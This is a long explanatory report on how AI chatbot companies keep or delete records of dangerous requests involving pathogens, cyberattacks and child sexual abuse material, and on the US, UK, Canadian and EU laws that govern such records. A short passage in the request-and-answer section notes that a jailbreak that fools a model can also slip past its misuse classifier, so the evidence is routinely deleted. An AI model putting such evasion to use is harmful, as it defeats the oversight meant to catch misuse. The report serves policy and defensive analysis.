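# Keeping evidence of AI misuse without storing hazardous content

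## What a record of a dangerous request contains

Companies that run AI chatbots keep records of what people type and what the models answer. Nearly all of these records are harmless, but a few come from people who want help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack or sexual images of children. The company may need to keep those records to find out who asked, improve the systems that catch such requests, show an auditor what it did, or give evidence in court. But they may contain hazardous content, meaning material that could do harm if it leaked, such as a working weapon protocol, attack code or an abuse image. Some hazardous content is also contraband, meaning it is illegal to possess for any purpose unless the law makes an exception.

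So every such company needs a policy on retention, the practice of keeping prompts and outputs for a set time after the model has processed them. The record of a request consists of several items that accumulate at different times, and some are much more dangerous to hold than others.

### One blocked request, stage by stage

In a hypothetical case, a man with a paid chatbot account uploads a scientific paper about a dangerous pathogen and asks for help using it to hurt people. The model refuses.

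The company knew a fair amount about the user before he typed anything. OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) lists name, contact details, date of birth and payment information among the account data it collects. The user's browser and device also send the internet address, device type and time of each request. These details contain no biology, but nobody can connect the request to a person without them.

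The record also contains the prompt and the uploaded file, which may be stored in different places. OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* explains that deleting a chat does not delete a file the user saved separately, so anyone trying to purge dangerous material has to look in both places.

Automated checks then run over what he sent. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) lists classifiers, reasoning models, hash-matching and blocklists. A misuse classifier is a model trained to recognise dangerous requests or answers, and it typically produces a score. If the score is high enough, the system adds a flag to record that the conversation was classified as breaking the rules. Hash-matching compares a short code computed from a file, called a hash, with the hashes of known files. A cryptographic hash changes completely if the file changes at all, while a perceptual hash,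 computed from an image, stays similar when someone resizes or slightly edits the picture. A company might also store an embedding, a list of numbers that a model uses to represent the meaning of a text or image. All of these are derived records, which a company can keep in place of the content.

The output stored for a blocked request depends on how it was blocked. When OpenAI's systems catch a prompt, the company typically warns the user or stops the model from responding, and it rarely bans anyone. If the model itself declines, the log holds a refusal, which is harmless. If a separate classifier cuts off an answer the model had already begun, part of that answer may exist on the company's servers even though the user never saw it.

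The last step is human review. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes a process in which trained staff look at the flagged exchange, the conversation around it and the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or refer the case for deeper investigation, and the company notifies the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk to others. Suppose the reviewer in the invented case writes a note on what the man seemed to want and what the company did. An appeal or a police referral would add more records. The note is also a derived record, but its safety depends on what the reviewer includes, because pasting in the dangerous paragraph to explain the decision creates another copy of it.

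### Request and answer

The man's prompt is mostly evidence of intent. It shows what he wanted and roughly how much he already knew, but someone who stole it would learn very little about pathogens. The hazard would have been in the answer, if the model had given one. A simple compromise is therefore to keep the requests and delete the answers. This works for refusals, since they contain nothing worth stealing.

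A request is harder to record safely when the user includes hazardous content in it. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) reports that some users upload child sexual abuse material (CSAM), which in many countries includes AI-generated images, and ask the model to describe it. The request itself then contains illegal material. Likewise, a hacker may paste in malicious code or stolen passwords and ask for help with them.

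The compromise also fails after a successful jailbreak, a prompt worded to get around a model's safeguards. The log then contains a real answer and the wording that produced it, which another person could try on the same model, so the prompt and the answer are both hazardous. Staff most want to read this record, because investigators need to know how much help the person got and engineers need to know what went wrong. It is the best evidence and would do the most harm if leaked, while a log of failed attempts shows plenty of intent but contains little dangerous material.

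A jailbreak that fools the model may also fool the misuse classifier. The classifier then won't flag the conversation, and routine deletion will remove it along with ordinary ones unless somebody finds it first.

### Which parts each use needs

Investigators need the widest selection: the prompts, the surrounding conversation, the account and device details, and enough of the answers to judge the harm. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, illustrate what a company can then learn from records derived from this material. They summarised 832 accounts that Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and extracted 13,873 observations of particular attack techniques from the summaries. They also gave each account a risk score out of 100, with up to 35 points for the threat the person posed,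 35 for the model's capacity to enable the harm and 30 for the impact. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second, and Anthropic updated its classifiers in response.

These summaries and scores provide a lot of insight, but Claude had to process the content first, grading each person's technical skill from their prompts and use of tools. Guru and colleagues also chose these accounts because Anthropic had enough detail on them, so any case with a thin record would have been excluded.

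Training a classifier requires the text or image and a correct label, but not the person's name. According to an older version of Anthropic's *Privacy Policy*, the company separates flagged content from the user's ID before training its safety classifiers on it, but may link the two again to enforce its rules. Anthropic also lists flagged conversations among the data it trains models on. Under Google's *Abuse monitoring* terms for developers who build on its Gemini models, employees may confirm or correct a flag. This produces a label that would be useful for training, but Google does not train any model on those logs. For the consumer Gemini apps, however, Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) lists updating safety classifiers as one purpose for processing users' information.

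An audit checks whether the company followed its own rules, and it can rely largely on derived records: scores, decisions, dates, and who opened what. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) describes a log that records every instance of human access and that reviewers cannot suppress or modify. OpenAI keeps a record of each erasure request, even after the data is erased, so that it can verify that it complied. To check whether the flags were right, however, an auditor needs at least a sample of the content, because without it the auditor can only compare the company's labels with one another.

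A record used in legal proceedings needs the exact words, a link to a person and some assurance that nobody has altered the text. In October, Constantin (2026) reported in *‘You are never truly anonymous’* that Anthropic had alerted police to a chat in which a Florida woman allegedly threatened to "shoot up" a sheriff's office. Deputies arrested her at home. This is an easy case for keeping evidence because a threat is not dangerous to store. In a weapons case, the prosecution might want to prove that the model's answer would have worked, and the defence that it would not. Both would then want the hazardous part of the answer.

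### Abuse images, biology and cyberattacks

How bad it is to hold the content depends heavily on what it is. An image of child sexual abuse is illegal to possess, and it harms its victim each time someone looks at it, even if that person is a well-meaning reviewer. American companies report such images to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) through its CyberTipline. A report can bring a preservation duty, a legal duty to keep particular material for a set time because it may be evidence. OpenAI notes that in the United States it is also illegal to test a model's defences with child sexual abuse material (CSAM), even if the material is simulated.

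Biological detail is usually lawful to hold, but it may help an attacker, and it stays useful because human bodies can't be patched the way software can. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* concerns people whose use of Claude, in the company's words, "could support biological weapons development". A scientist's dangerous question can look much like an ordinary one, so a reviewer may need to read the technical detail, and not just a label such as "biology, high risk", to tell them apart.

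Records of cyber misuse can also include other people's data. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, a suspected Russian espionage group used AI to extract and organise hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. In another, criminals took more than a terabyte from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records. When a model sorts stolen data, some of it can end up in the model's logs, along with the attack code, and the victims may never have used a chatbot. Much of this material loses value as companies fix the flaws and people change their passwords, but a stolen national identity number may stay valid for decades.

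### How long companies keep it

The three companies publish their ordinary retention periods, which differ a good deal between their products. Anthropic gives Claude's periods in *How long do you store my data?* for consumers and *How long do you store my organization’s data?* for businesses and developers. In the table, "API" means the connection developers use to build a model into their own software.

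| Company | Service | Ordinary conversations | Flagged, reviewed or banned | Date of terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude, consumer plans | Gone within 30 days of the user deleting them | Content up to 2 years, scores up to 7 | Undated |
| Anthropic | Claude API | Up to 30 days | Content up to 2 years, scores up to 7 | Undated |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT | Gone within 30 days of the user deleting them | Longer, with no fixed period | May 18, 2026 |
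| OpenAI | OpenAI API | Abuse logs up to 30 days | Longer if the law or protection from harm requires it | Undated |
| Google | Gemini apps | 18 months by default, or 72 hours if the user turns activity-saving off | Human-reviewed chats up to 3 years | May 5, 2026 |
| Google | Gemini API | 55 days | No separate period | Undated |
| Google | Google Cloud | No abuse log by default | Suspicious prompts up to 90 days | Undated |

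Anthropic set a separate 30-day retention rule for its strongest models in June 2026 and relaxed it in September (Willing, 2026, *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*). Legal obligations can override any of these periods. In its response to the New York Times' court demands for user data, OpenAI promises to delete chats within 30 days unless it must keep them for legal or security reasons.

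Two of these arrangements leave incomplete records. Anthropic deletes a flagged conversation after two years but may keep its score for another five, so the company can still see that it judged the conversation dangerous but can no longer check whether it was right. Google disconnects the Gemini chats that its service providers review from the user's account and keeps them for up to three years, even if the user deletes their history. Such a chat could still be used to train a classifier, or do harm if it leaked, but it is not much help in finding the person who wrote it.

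### Five answers and two disputes

Proposals for handling these records fall into five broad groups:

1. Keep the full content under strong security, because nobody can predict which detail an investigation will need.
2. Keep almost nothing, as under zero data retention (ZDR), where the AI company stores no prompts or outputs once it has processed a request, because thieves cannot steal what the company does not have.
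3. Keep hashes, labels and other derived records, and delete the content itself.
4. Put the content in escrow, which is custody by a party other than the one that wants it, with release only on agreed conditions.
5. Keep one store with graded access (also called tiered access), under rules that let different people see different amounts according to need and vetting.

Real systems mix these. For example, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes an exception to zero data retention in which the company keeps images for manual review and reporting if its systems flag them as possible child sexual abuse material.

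Part of the disagreement is about values, such as how much privacy to give up for how much safety. But much of it rests on two questions of fact. One is whether misuse classifiers need real material from real users, or whether synthetic data (training examples written by a model or staff) works as well. If it does, a company loses one of its main reasons for storing dangerous conversations, at least except for abuse images, where making the examples may itself be a crime.

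It is unclear whether police, courts and auditors can act on a record that lacks the content. A hash and a reviewer's note might be enough to open an inquiry but not to convict anyone. It may also be possible to check content without reading it, for instance inside a secure enclave, which is protected hardware that processes data its operator cannot read and can prove which program it is running. If outsiders would accept that kind of evidence, deleting the content would weaken the record much less than it seems to. If they would not, somebody has to keep the content, and the remaining question is who should.

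## The law on keeping child sexual abuse material as evidence

A company that finds attack code in its logs has a good deal of choice about whether to keep it, but its handling of child sexual abuse material is mostly determined by law. In the United States, possessing an abuse image is a crime, yet a company that finds one on its service has to report it and then keep it for a year. Congress reconciled these rules by shielding companies from prosecution for reporting and preserving the image. It is much less clear what else a company may do with the image during that year.

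### From the ban to the report

Federal criminal law bans possession of child sexual abuse material in section 2252A of title 18 of the U.S. Code. The ban applies to knowing possession, so a company does not break it when a user uploads an image that nobody there has noticed, but may break it by keeping the image after finding out.

Section 2258A of the U.S. Code, *Reporting requirements of providers*, requires an online service to report an apparent offence to NCMEC's CyberTipline as soon as reasonably possible after it obtains "actual knowledge" of the facts. OpenAI accepts that this duty applies to itself and to other developers of frontier models. If the facts suggest only that someone is planning or about to commit an offence, the service may report it but does not have to.

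This distinction is hard to apply to chatbots. A user who uploads an abuse image has apparently committed an offence, so the company must report it. If a user types a request for such an image and the chatbot refuses, no image is produced. The request looks closer to a planned offence, which would make reporting optional, although a prosecutor might call it an attempt.

Mandatory reporting also covers some conversations without pictures. In May 2024, the *Revising Existing Procedures On Reporting via Technology Act* (2024), or REPORT Act, added child sex trafficking and the enticement of minors to the mandatory category. A chat in which a man describes how he is grooming a real child may therefore require a report.

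The REPORT Act also raised the fines for knowingly and willfully failing to report. The maximum for a first failure rose from $150,000 to $850,000 for services with at least 100 million monthly users and to $600,000 for smaller ones. For later failures, it rose from $300,000 to $1 million for the larger services and to $850,000 for the smaller ones.

However, section 2258A does not require a service to monitor its users or scan their files for abuse images. A service that never scanned would seldom have the actual knowledge that triggers the duty to report, so much of the reporting depends on scanning that companies choose to do.

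The section also leaves the contents of a report to the company's "sole discretion". A company may include the user's identity, internet address and location, the time of the upload, the image itself and the complete communication around it, but it can comply by sending little more than a file and an account name. NCMEC reviews the report and makes it available to police in the United States or abroad.

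### A year in secure storage

The company must keep the contents of the report for one year from the day it submits the report. Until Congress amended the section in 2018, the period ran from the day NCMEC confirmed receipt. Before the REPORT Act, the period was only 90 days, which was short for a case that had to pass through NCMEC to a police force, possibly in another country, before anyone contacted the company with questions.

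Along with the image, the company must preserve any other images, data or files that are reasonably accessible and may provide context about the material or the person. Before 2018, the only other files it had to preserve were those mixed in with the abuse images in the same communication or folder. For a chatbot, the broader wording seems to include the prompts before and after the upload, the model's answers and perhaps other conversations on the same account. A company that normally keeps requests but deletes answers would have to keep both for the reported user.

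An optional report appears to have the same effect. The preservation rule applies to any report made under the subsection, which covers both mandatory and optional reports, so a company that voluntarily reports a planned offence probably also has to store the contents of the report for a year.

The company must keep the material in a secure location and limit staff access to what the preservation duty requires. Since May 2025 it has also had to store the material in a way consistent with the latest Cybersecurity Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency. The framework is a general guide to managing cyber risk and largely leaves the choice of specific safeguards to the company.

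The REPORT Act also lets a company keep the material for longer than a year, with no maximum, if its purpose is to reduce the spread of online child sexual exploitation or to prevent it. This matters to anyone who favours keeping the full content, because investigators sometimes link an old image to a new suspect years later. But keeping it longer is voluntary, so police cannot count on a particular company having done so.

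The rules for ending storage are less detailed. Section 2258B, which contains the immunity, requires a company to permanently destroy an image if a law enforcement agency asks it to. Neither section sets a deletion date for the more common case, in which the year ends without such a request. A company that is not keeping the image for child protection then has no legal reason to hold it, and the ban on possession still applies. The cautious course is to delete the image promptly or to record, before the year ends, the purpose for keeping it.

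### What the immunity covers

Section 2258B bars civil claims and criminal charges that arise from a company's "reporting or preservation responsibilities". It protects the company and its directors, officers, employees and agents. Counsel Stack's copy of the section, *Limited liability for the reporting, storage, and handling of certain visual depictions*, is current through Public Law 119-99 and shows no amendment since the REPORT Act.

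A company loses the protection if it or one of its staff engages in intentional misconduct, acts with actual malice, or recklessly disregards a substantial risk of causing physical injury without legal justification. It also loses the protection if it acts for a purpose unrelated to its responsibilities under the reporting and preservation rules, or under the related rules on disclosing customers' communications. Before 2024 these exceptions applied to "a claim", which could be read as covering only civil suits. Congress changed the wording to "a claim or charge", so prosecutors can now rely on them too.

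To keep the protection, the company must also minimise the number of employees with access to the images and destroy the images when police ask.

None of this clearly covers research or training a misuse classifier. Suppose a company holds 5,000 images that it has reported, and its safety team wants to use them to train a system that recognises new ones. Storing the images for the first year is preservation, and the immunity applies. Copying them to the computers that train the model creates more copies and gives more people access, and neither the reporting duty nor the preservation duty requires it. A charge over those copies would therefore arise from the training rather than from either duty.

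The company's best reply would rely on the option to keep material for longer, which the REPORT Act allows for the purpose of "reducing the proliferation" of exploitation. Training a classifier could count as serving that purpose, because a good classifier stops people from sharing abuse images. The exception for unrelated purposes might then not apply either. This is a serious argument, but for that purpose the Act authorises a company only to preserve the material. The older limit on access is still in force and allows staff only the access they need to comply with the preservation rules. Opening the images to label them is hard to justify under that limit.

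Congress also seems to write a separate protection when it wants to cover another activity. In the REPORT Act, it protected people who report images of themselves as children, and vendors that NCMEC hires to support its work. The vendors must use end-to-end encryption or an equivalent standard, undergo an independent cybersecurity audit every year, and fix any problems the auditor finds. Negligence alone is enough for a vendor to lose its protection, but not for an ordinary online service. The Act contains no similar provision for a company that trains classifiers.

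Even storing abuse material for the police may require specific legal protection. Congress Docket's *A bill to limit liability for certain entities* (2025) tracks a proposal to protect companies that store such material for law enforcement agencies. The Senate passed it by unanimous consent on May 20, 2026, and the House received it the next day. There would be little need for the bill if existing immunity clearly covered everyone who holds these images for a good reason.

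### Who holds the images once a case begins

After a company reports images, section 2258A lets police share details from the report with the company if this helps it respond to a warrant or other legal process. It does not authorise them to send the company any images, so a company that deleted its copy too early cannot expect the police to replace it.

The defence also has restricted access. Police may disclose a report to the defendant or the defendant's lawyer, subject to section 3509(m) of title 18, which keeps abuse images in the care, custody and control of the government or the court during a criminal case. This protects the victim from further copies, but it burdens the accused, because the defence has to examine the images where they are held. An expert who wants to test whether a picture came from a camera or an image generator has to bring the necessary tools to that location.

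The *STOP CSAM Act of 2026* (Grassley and Durbin, 2026) proposes extending these arrangements to civil suits by victims. Courts would have to refuse any request to copy the images, but the parties, their lawyers and their experts would get "ample opportunity" to inspect them at the court or a government facility. A judge could order either side to supply the equipment needed to store the images. The bill would also apply the custody rules to some obscene images of identifiable children that fall outside the main legal definition.

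So in the American system, someone other than the parties already holds the evidence, at least in court. The company's own copy is mainly useful earlier, while police are still deciding whether there is a case, and for preserving surrounding records that were not included in the report.

### When the company has promised to keep nothing

OpenAI justifies its CSAM exception to zero data retention (ZDR) by citing its legal duty to report, but that duty explains only part of the exception. US law does not require OpenAI to scan images. The company chooses to scan them, and its legal obligations depend on what it finds. It also keeps flagged images before anyone is certain what they show, because a classifier might flag an innocent family photograph and a person has to check. Once OpenAI confirms and reports an abuse image, it must preserve the image for a year, regardless of what it promised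 the customer.

The resulting record may be incomplete. OpenAI's exception mentions images but not the prompts around them. If those prompts are already gone when a reviewer confirms the image, they are no longer reasonably accessible, and the company probably has no duty to preserve them. Police would get the image but might never learn what the user asked the model to do with it. They might not learn who the user was either, since the account often belongs to a business that has built its own product on the model, and police would then have to ask that business for its records.

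### Britain, Canada and the European Union

British law also bans possession, but it relies more on defences than on a detailed scheme for preservation. Under the Criminal Justice Act 1988, a person who has an indecent photograph of a child has a defence if they had a legitimate reason for it, if they had not seen it and had no cause to suspect what it was, or if someone sent it unasked and they did not keep it for an unreasonable time. The Protection of Children Act 1978 covers making and distributing images, and the courts treat copying a file as making an image. The 1978 Act has a defence for copies a person needs to make to prevent, detect or investigate crime.

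A memorandum between the Crown Prosecution Service and the police gives guidance on people who come across these images in their work. The relevant factors include how quickly they reported the image and how securely they handled it. The memorandum offers some reassurance to a careful company, but it does not bind a court. A British company would have to justify however long it held the image, whereas an American one can cite a one-year period in the US statute.

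Canada sets a fixed period for preserving data and is making it much longer. Justice Canada's *An Act respecting the mandatory reporting of Internet child sexual abuse* (2011) applies to anyone who provides an internet service to the public. According to the law firm Osler, if a provider has reasonable grounds to believe that someone has used its service to commit an offence, it must notify the police and preserve the related computer data for 21 days. If someone tells a provider about an internet address where child sexual abuse material may be available, the provider must report the address to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection.

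In June 2026 Canada enacted the Protecting Victims Act, which extends the 21 days to a year. According to the announcement *Canada restores mandatory minimums to keep kids safe from predators* in the Winchester Sun, the aim is to stop evidence from disappearing before police and prosecutors can act. The law also gives prosecutors five years instead of two to charge a provider that fails to report. Under the amended text from Justice Canada, the provider must destroy the data as soon as feasible after the year ends, unless a court order requires the provider to keep it. These amendments were not yet in force in August 2026.

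The same reform exempts companies that report under another country's law. An American chatbot company that reports a Canadian user to NCMEC would not also have to notify the Canadian police. Since the Canadian duty to preserve evidence is tied to that notification, the company would probably have to follow the American rule instead, which requires it to keep the evidence for a year. Canadian police would depend on NCMEC to pass the report on.

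The European Union's ePrivacy Directive protects the confidentiality of messages, so email and messaging services need an exception before they can voluntarily scan for abuse images. An earlier exception lapsed on April 3, 2026, because the European Parliament and the member states could not agree on an extension in time (Council of the EU, *Outcome of the European Parliament's second reading*, 2026). They restored it in July, though services with end-to-end encryption remain outside it (Euronews, *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028*, 2026). The new exception runs until April 3, 2028 (CADE Project, *Council of the EU approves interim rules to resume voluntary detection*). Negotiations continue on a permanent law that the European Commission proposed in 2022.

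Under the regulation text from the Council of the EU, a service that detects suspected abuse may store the data securely for particular purposes, including reporting the case, blocking the user's account and creating a hash. If an image doesn't match known material, a person must confirm what it is before the service reports it. The service must delete the data as soon as it is no longer strictly necessary, and no later than 12 months after detection.

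This is close to the American year, but it is a maximum, whereas the American year is a minimum that a company may exceed. The European period also starts at detection, and the American one at the report. If a company detects an image on March 1 and reports it on March 8, the European limit expires a week before the American duty does. The European text leaves other duties to preserve data under "Union or national law" unaffected, but it is doubtful whether that includes United States law.

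It is also unclear how much the exception matters for chatbots. It covers interpersonal communications services, such as webmail and messaging, and a conversation between one person and a model is not obviously interpersonal. An AI assistant inside a messaging app might fall under the rules even if the same assistant on its own website does not.

| Place | Duty to report | Time kept | Who may hold the images | When to destroy |
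|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes, to NCMEC, once the company has actual knowledge | One year from the report, or longer by choice for child protection | The company, with minimal staff access; NCMEC; police; the government or court during a case | When police ask; no fixed date otherwise |
| United Kingdom | The Online Safety Act 2023 provides for reports to the National Crime Agency | No fixed period in the possession defences | Police, prosecutors and others with a legitimate reason | When the legitimate reason ends |
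| Canada | Yes, to the police; known internet addresses go to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection | 21 days, rising to one year under the 2026 amendments | The provider, for the police | As soon as feasible after the period ends, unless a court orders otherwise |
| European Union, temporary rules | No, detection and reporting are voluntary | At most 12 months from detection | The service, in secure storage; police and child-protection bodies that receive its reports | As soon as the data is no longer strictly necessary |

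### Liability for images that users create

These rules mostly assume that a user uploads an image to the service, but a generative model can also produce one. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers for User-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (Mojica-Hanke, Goger and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the people who run the model could then also be criminally liable under German law. The team's computer scientists wrote scenarios, and its two legal scholars and two public prosecutors specialising in cybercrime analysed each one separately and then worked through their disagreements.

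The analysis starts with a model that a user downloads and runs at home, then varies one feature at a time. In most of these scenarios, the user is the main offender, and the person legally responsible for the model may be liable for aiding the crime. German criminal law punishes individuals, not companies, so that person could be a chief executive or an independent developer. The prosecution has to prove intent, but consciously accepting the risk can be enough.

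Storing users' requests and images does not automatically create liability, but it can once the responsible person actually knows that the data includes abuse images, because they must then block or remove the material without delay. Leaving it in place could count as an intentional decision to keep it available. Selling the stored histories while knowing what they contain would be more serious, and could make the seller a main offender for distributing the images.

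A company that responds to this by not looking at its logs may still be exposed to prosecution. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues found that weak moderation, or none, may suggest that the provider consciously accepted the risk. Banning abuse images in the terms of use doesn't help much either, because a prosecutor could cite the ban to show that the provider had foreseen the problem. They recommend running models on the provider's own servers, where staff can monitor use and update the safeguards. This makes abuse easier to prevent, but it also makes the provider more likely to acquire the knowledge that obliges it to act.

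The study interprets statutes using invented scenarios, so a court could disagree. The storage rule may be especially open to challenge because it comes from European law on hosting information that users provide, which is not quite the same as an image the company's own model generated at a user's request. The rule also conflicts somewhat with American law. Blocking an image could let the company keep a secure copy for the police, but removing it altogether would not. German prosecutors can pursue some CSAM offences committed entirely abroad, so an American company cannot assume that only American law applies.

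### The STOP CSAM Act

The US Congress is considering the STOP CSAM Act, which would let victims sue online services over child sexual abuse material. Its sponsor, Senator Josh Hawley, announced in July that it had joined a package of amendments to the Senate's annual defence bill (Senator Hawley's office, *Hawley Negotiates Inclusion of STOP CSAM Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). Mollenkamp's *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* (2026) reported that it was still there on November 17. The House version of the defence bill does not contain the right to sue, according to *The STOP CSAM Act in US defence bill negotiations and end-to-end encryption* (2026), and as of December 5 the two chambers had not published a final text.

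The June version would let a victim sue a company that intentionally, knowingly or recklessly hosts or stores CSAM. The victim could recover either their actual losses or $300,000, plus legal fees, and would face no deadline for suing. Recklessness usually means being aware of a substantial risk and disregarding it, which is easier to prove than knowledge.

This would make the limits of the existing immunity more important. Section 2258B already bars civil claims over preservation, so a copy that a company holds for its one-year preservation duty should be safe. That protection may not cover a copy that stays on a server because nobody remembered to delete it, or one that an engineer has moved into a training set. Companies would have more reason to keep a precise inventory of these images and to delete them on time. They might also become less willing to keep evidence for longer than a year,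 even though Congress created that option to protect children.

The main public dispute is about encryption. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues that a court could find a company reckless over messages it cannot read, and that companies would weaken their encryption to avoid being sued. More than 100 organisations that work against child exploitation and trafficking support the bill, arguing that lawsuits would finally make companies change their behaviour. The June text partly addresses the concern about encryption, as it would bar courts from holding a company liable solely because it used encryption or could not decrypt something.

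That clause could matter for AI companies too, because OpenAI is developing a form of storage in which only the customer has the encryption keys. The company could not lose a case merely for offering this storage, but where the rules of evidence allow, a victim's lawyers could use the decision to offer it to help prove motive or intent.

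## The law on keeping other dangerous material and chat logs

The United States, Britain and the European Union have no equivalent of the CSAM rules for conversations about pathogens or cyberattacks. No statute requires an AI company to report such a conversation to a central body, preserve it for a year and then destroy it. The company has to work out what to do from laws with other purposes. Criminal law restricts some dangerous information, privacy law limits how long a company may hold records about people, and new AI laws require it to document serious incidents.

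Police and courts can also order a company to keep records it already has. In the United States, investigators can require a communications or storage provider to preserve records for 90 days, renewable for another 90, while they seek a warrant or other legal process. A chatbot company probably counts as such a provider. In a lawsuit, a judge can order much broader preservation, as one did with OpenAI in 2025. New EU e-evidence rules require providers to appoint a legal representative to receive judicial orders for collecting or preserving evidence, according to GNET (2026), a research network on extremism and technology. GNET expects that, until the EU and the United States reach an agreement on data transfers, these rules will apply only to providers established in the EU.

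None of these orders can recover a conversation the company has already deleted, so their usefulness depends largely on how long the company keeps records before anyone asks for them.

### Possessing dangerous information

British terrorism law comes closest to treating dangerous text as contraband. *Terrorism Act 2000, Section 58* (2000) makes it an offence to collect, record or possess information "of a kind likely to be useful" to someone committing or preparing an act of terrorism. Since 2019, the offence has also covered viewing such information online. The maximum sentence is 15 years, and the offence does not require an intention to use the information.

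A log that contains a working weapon protocol seems to fit this description, so the company would need the section's defence of reasonable excuse. The Act gives three examples: neither knowing nor having reason to believe that the document contained such information, working as a journalist, and doing academic research. Other excuses can succeed. Investigating misuse of one's own product is a good candidate, but the Act does not mention it, so the company would have to persuade a court.

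A company can say it did not know what was in the millions of conversations that nobody has examined. That excuse becomes much weaker once a classifier flags a conversation, and it no longer applies once a reviewer reads the dangerous part. From then on, the company should be able to explain why it still has the text and who can open it. Prosecutors seem very unlikely to charge a company that restricts the record to its investigators. An engineer who copies it to a laptop out of curiosity would have a much weaker defence.

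British law also makes it an offence to withhold information from the police without a reasonable excuse if it could help prevent an act of terrorism. This may require someone at the company to report what they have read, but it does not set how long the company must keep the log.

The Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* (2003) explains that US federal law (18 U.S.C. 842(p)) bans teaching, demonstrating or distributing information on making or using explosives, destructive devices or weapons of mass destruction. The ban applies only if the offender intends someone to use the information in a federal crime of violence or knows that the recipient intends to do so. Storing a dangerous answer is neither teaching nor distribution, so a company can keep the log without breaking this law.

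The law is more relevant to the answer itself. An abridged version of the Congressional Research Service report notes that courts have treated electronic transmission as distribution in other contexts, and that prosecutors could also use laws on conspiracy and aiding a crime. If a user states a violent purpose and the model helps anyway, the log shows what the user said and when. Prosecutors would still have to prove that the company knew, and an unread log is poor proof of that, but a log that staff had read before letting the user continue would be much more damaging.

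Secrecy law may restrict records that contain nuclear weapon designs. A company should also check British and German laws on hacking tools before it stores or shares attack code.

### The EU's six-month rule for terrorist content

The EU has a preservation rule for dangerous text, but it applies to public posts. Regulation 2021/784, on EUR-Lex, lets national authorities order a hosting service to remove terrorist content within one hour. Article 6 requires the service to keep the removed content for six months. The same duty applies to content removed under the special measures a service must adopt after an authority finds that the service is exposed to terrorist content.

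The definition of terrorist content includes some of what a chatbot might write, because it covers instructions for making or using explosives, firearms, other weapons or noxious substances to commit a terrorist offence. When a service removes a post, it must keep the content and any related data that the removal would otherwise delete, which can include the account holder's identity, login times and internet address.

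Article 6 allows a service to store the content for complaints or appeals by the person who posted it, who may want it restored, and for preventing, detecting, investigating or prosecuting terrorist offences. The service must secure the stored material and may open it only for these purposes. After six months, an authority or court can require further storage only for as long as the material is needed for an ongoing review of the removal. This rule does not allow an extension for a slow criminal investigation, so police have to obtain the material within the six months or use another legal power.

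This is a useful model for AI logs because it gives a reason for keeping the content, limits who may use it and sets a deadline for action. It also protects the user, who cannot easily contest a decision about a post that no longer exists. But six months could be too short for a biological case where the first conversation looks harmless until a second one a year later.

The rule would not clearly allow a company to train a misuse classifier on the stored material. According to the regulation's introductory text, the service stores the content so that police can check it and decide whether they need it, and training would probably go beyond that purpose. The company could still argue that a better classifier helps to detect terrorist offences.

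The regulation does not cover ordinary chatbot conversations, because it applies only to services that make information available to a potentially unlimited number of people. If a user publishes a conversation through a public link, the regulation might cover that copy, but it still would not cover the original. The European Commission was due to evaluate the regulation in 2026, according to FRA, the EU's fundamental rights agency. Extending Article 6 to private conversations would be a large change, because the regulation does not require services to monitor everything they store.

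### What privacy law allows

The main European limit on keeping chats is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which also applies to American companies that offer chatbots to people in the EU. Under its data minimisation principle, a company may hold only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose. Under its storage limitation principle, the company may not keep that data in a form that identifies people for longer than the purpose requires, though neither principle sets a number of days.

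The company also needs a legal basis for keeping a flagged chat. Consent would work badly, because users could withdraw it as soon as the company caught them. The more natural basis is "legitimate interests". The company must identify a real interest and show that keeping the data is necessary for it and that the user's interests and rights do not outweigh it. Stopping people from using its product to build weapons is clearly a real interest. The GDPR's introductory text also recognises a legitimate interest in reporting possible crimes to the authorities.

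Necessity is harder to show. A company has little reason to keep the full text if a score and a two-line summary are enough, but a strong reason if an investigator needs the exact words to tell a vaccine researcher from an attacker. The company therefore cannot fully settle its legal position until it knows whether classifiers need real material and whether police and auditors can work without it, both of which are disputed.

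The company has to do this exercise separately for each purpose. It might need the text for three months to decide an appeal, for a year to look for linked accounts, and for longer, with the user's name removed, to train a classifier. Anthropic keeps scores longer than content, which fits this approach because a score usually reveals less about a person.

Deleting the content can also create a privacy problem. The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate and lets people have errors corrected, but a score is hard to check or correct once the content behind it is gone. A policy of keeping scores for years should therefore include a way to remove or discount those that nobody can check any more.

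The GDPR may still apply to a conversation after the company removes the user's name. If the company can link the text back to the account, the text is still personal data for that company. Even if it can't, a chat that mentions someone's laboratory, employer and home town may identify them. Anonymous text is exempt, but anonymizing a long conversation may mean removing the details that made it suspicious.

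Under the GDPR, private companies also generally need authorisation in EU or national law to use data about criminal offences. This restriction might apply to a reviewer's note that a user "tried to obtain a biological weapon", although it is unclear how far it covers unproven suspicions. A careful reviewer would record what the user asked and which company rule the request broke, without saying that the user committed a crime.

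Users can ask a company to erase their data. The company can refuse if it needs the data for legal claims, or if EU law or the law of an EU member state requires it to keep the data. An American duty to preserve a chat does not meet that second condition, so the company would need another ground, such as a legal claim.

### Record-keeping under the new AI laws

Current AI laws mainly require companies to describe incidents rather than keep misuse logs. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on the providers of the most advanced general-purpose models, a group the European Commission describes as small. Those providers can comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which includes the Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

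A company that signs the code must report a serious incident to the EU's AI Office within a period that depends on the harm:

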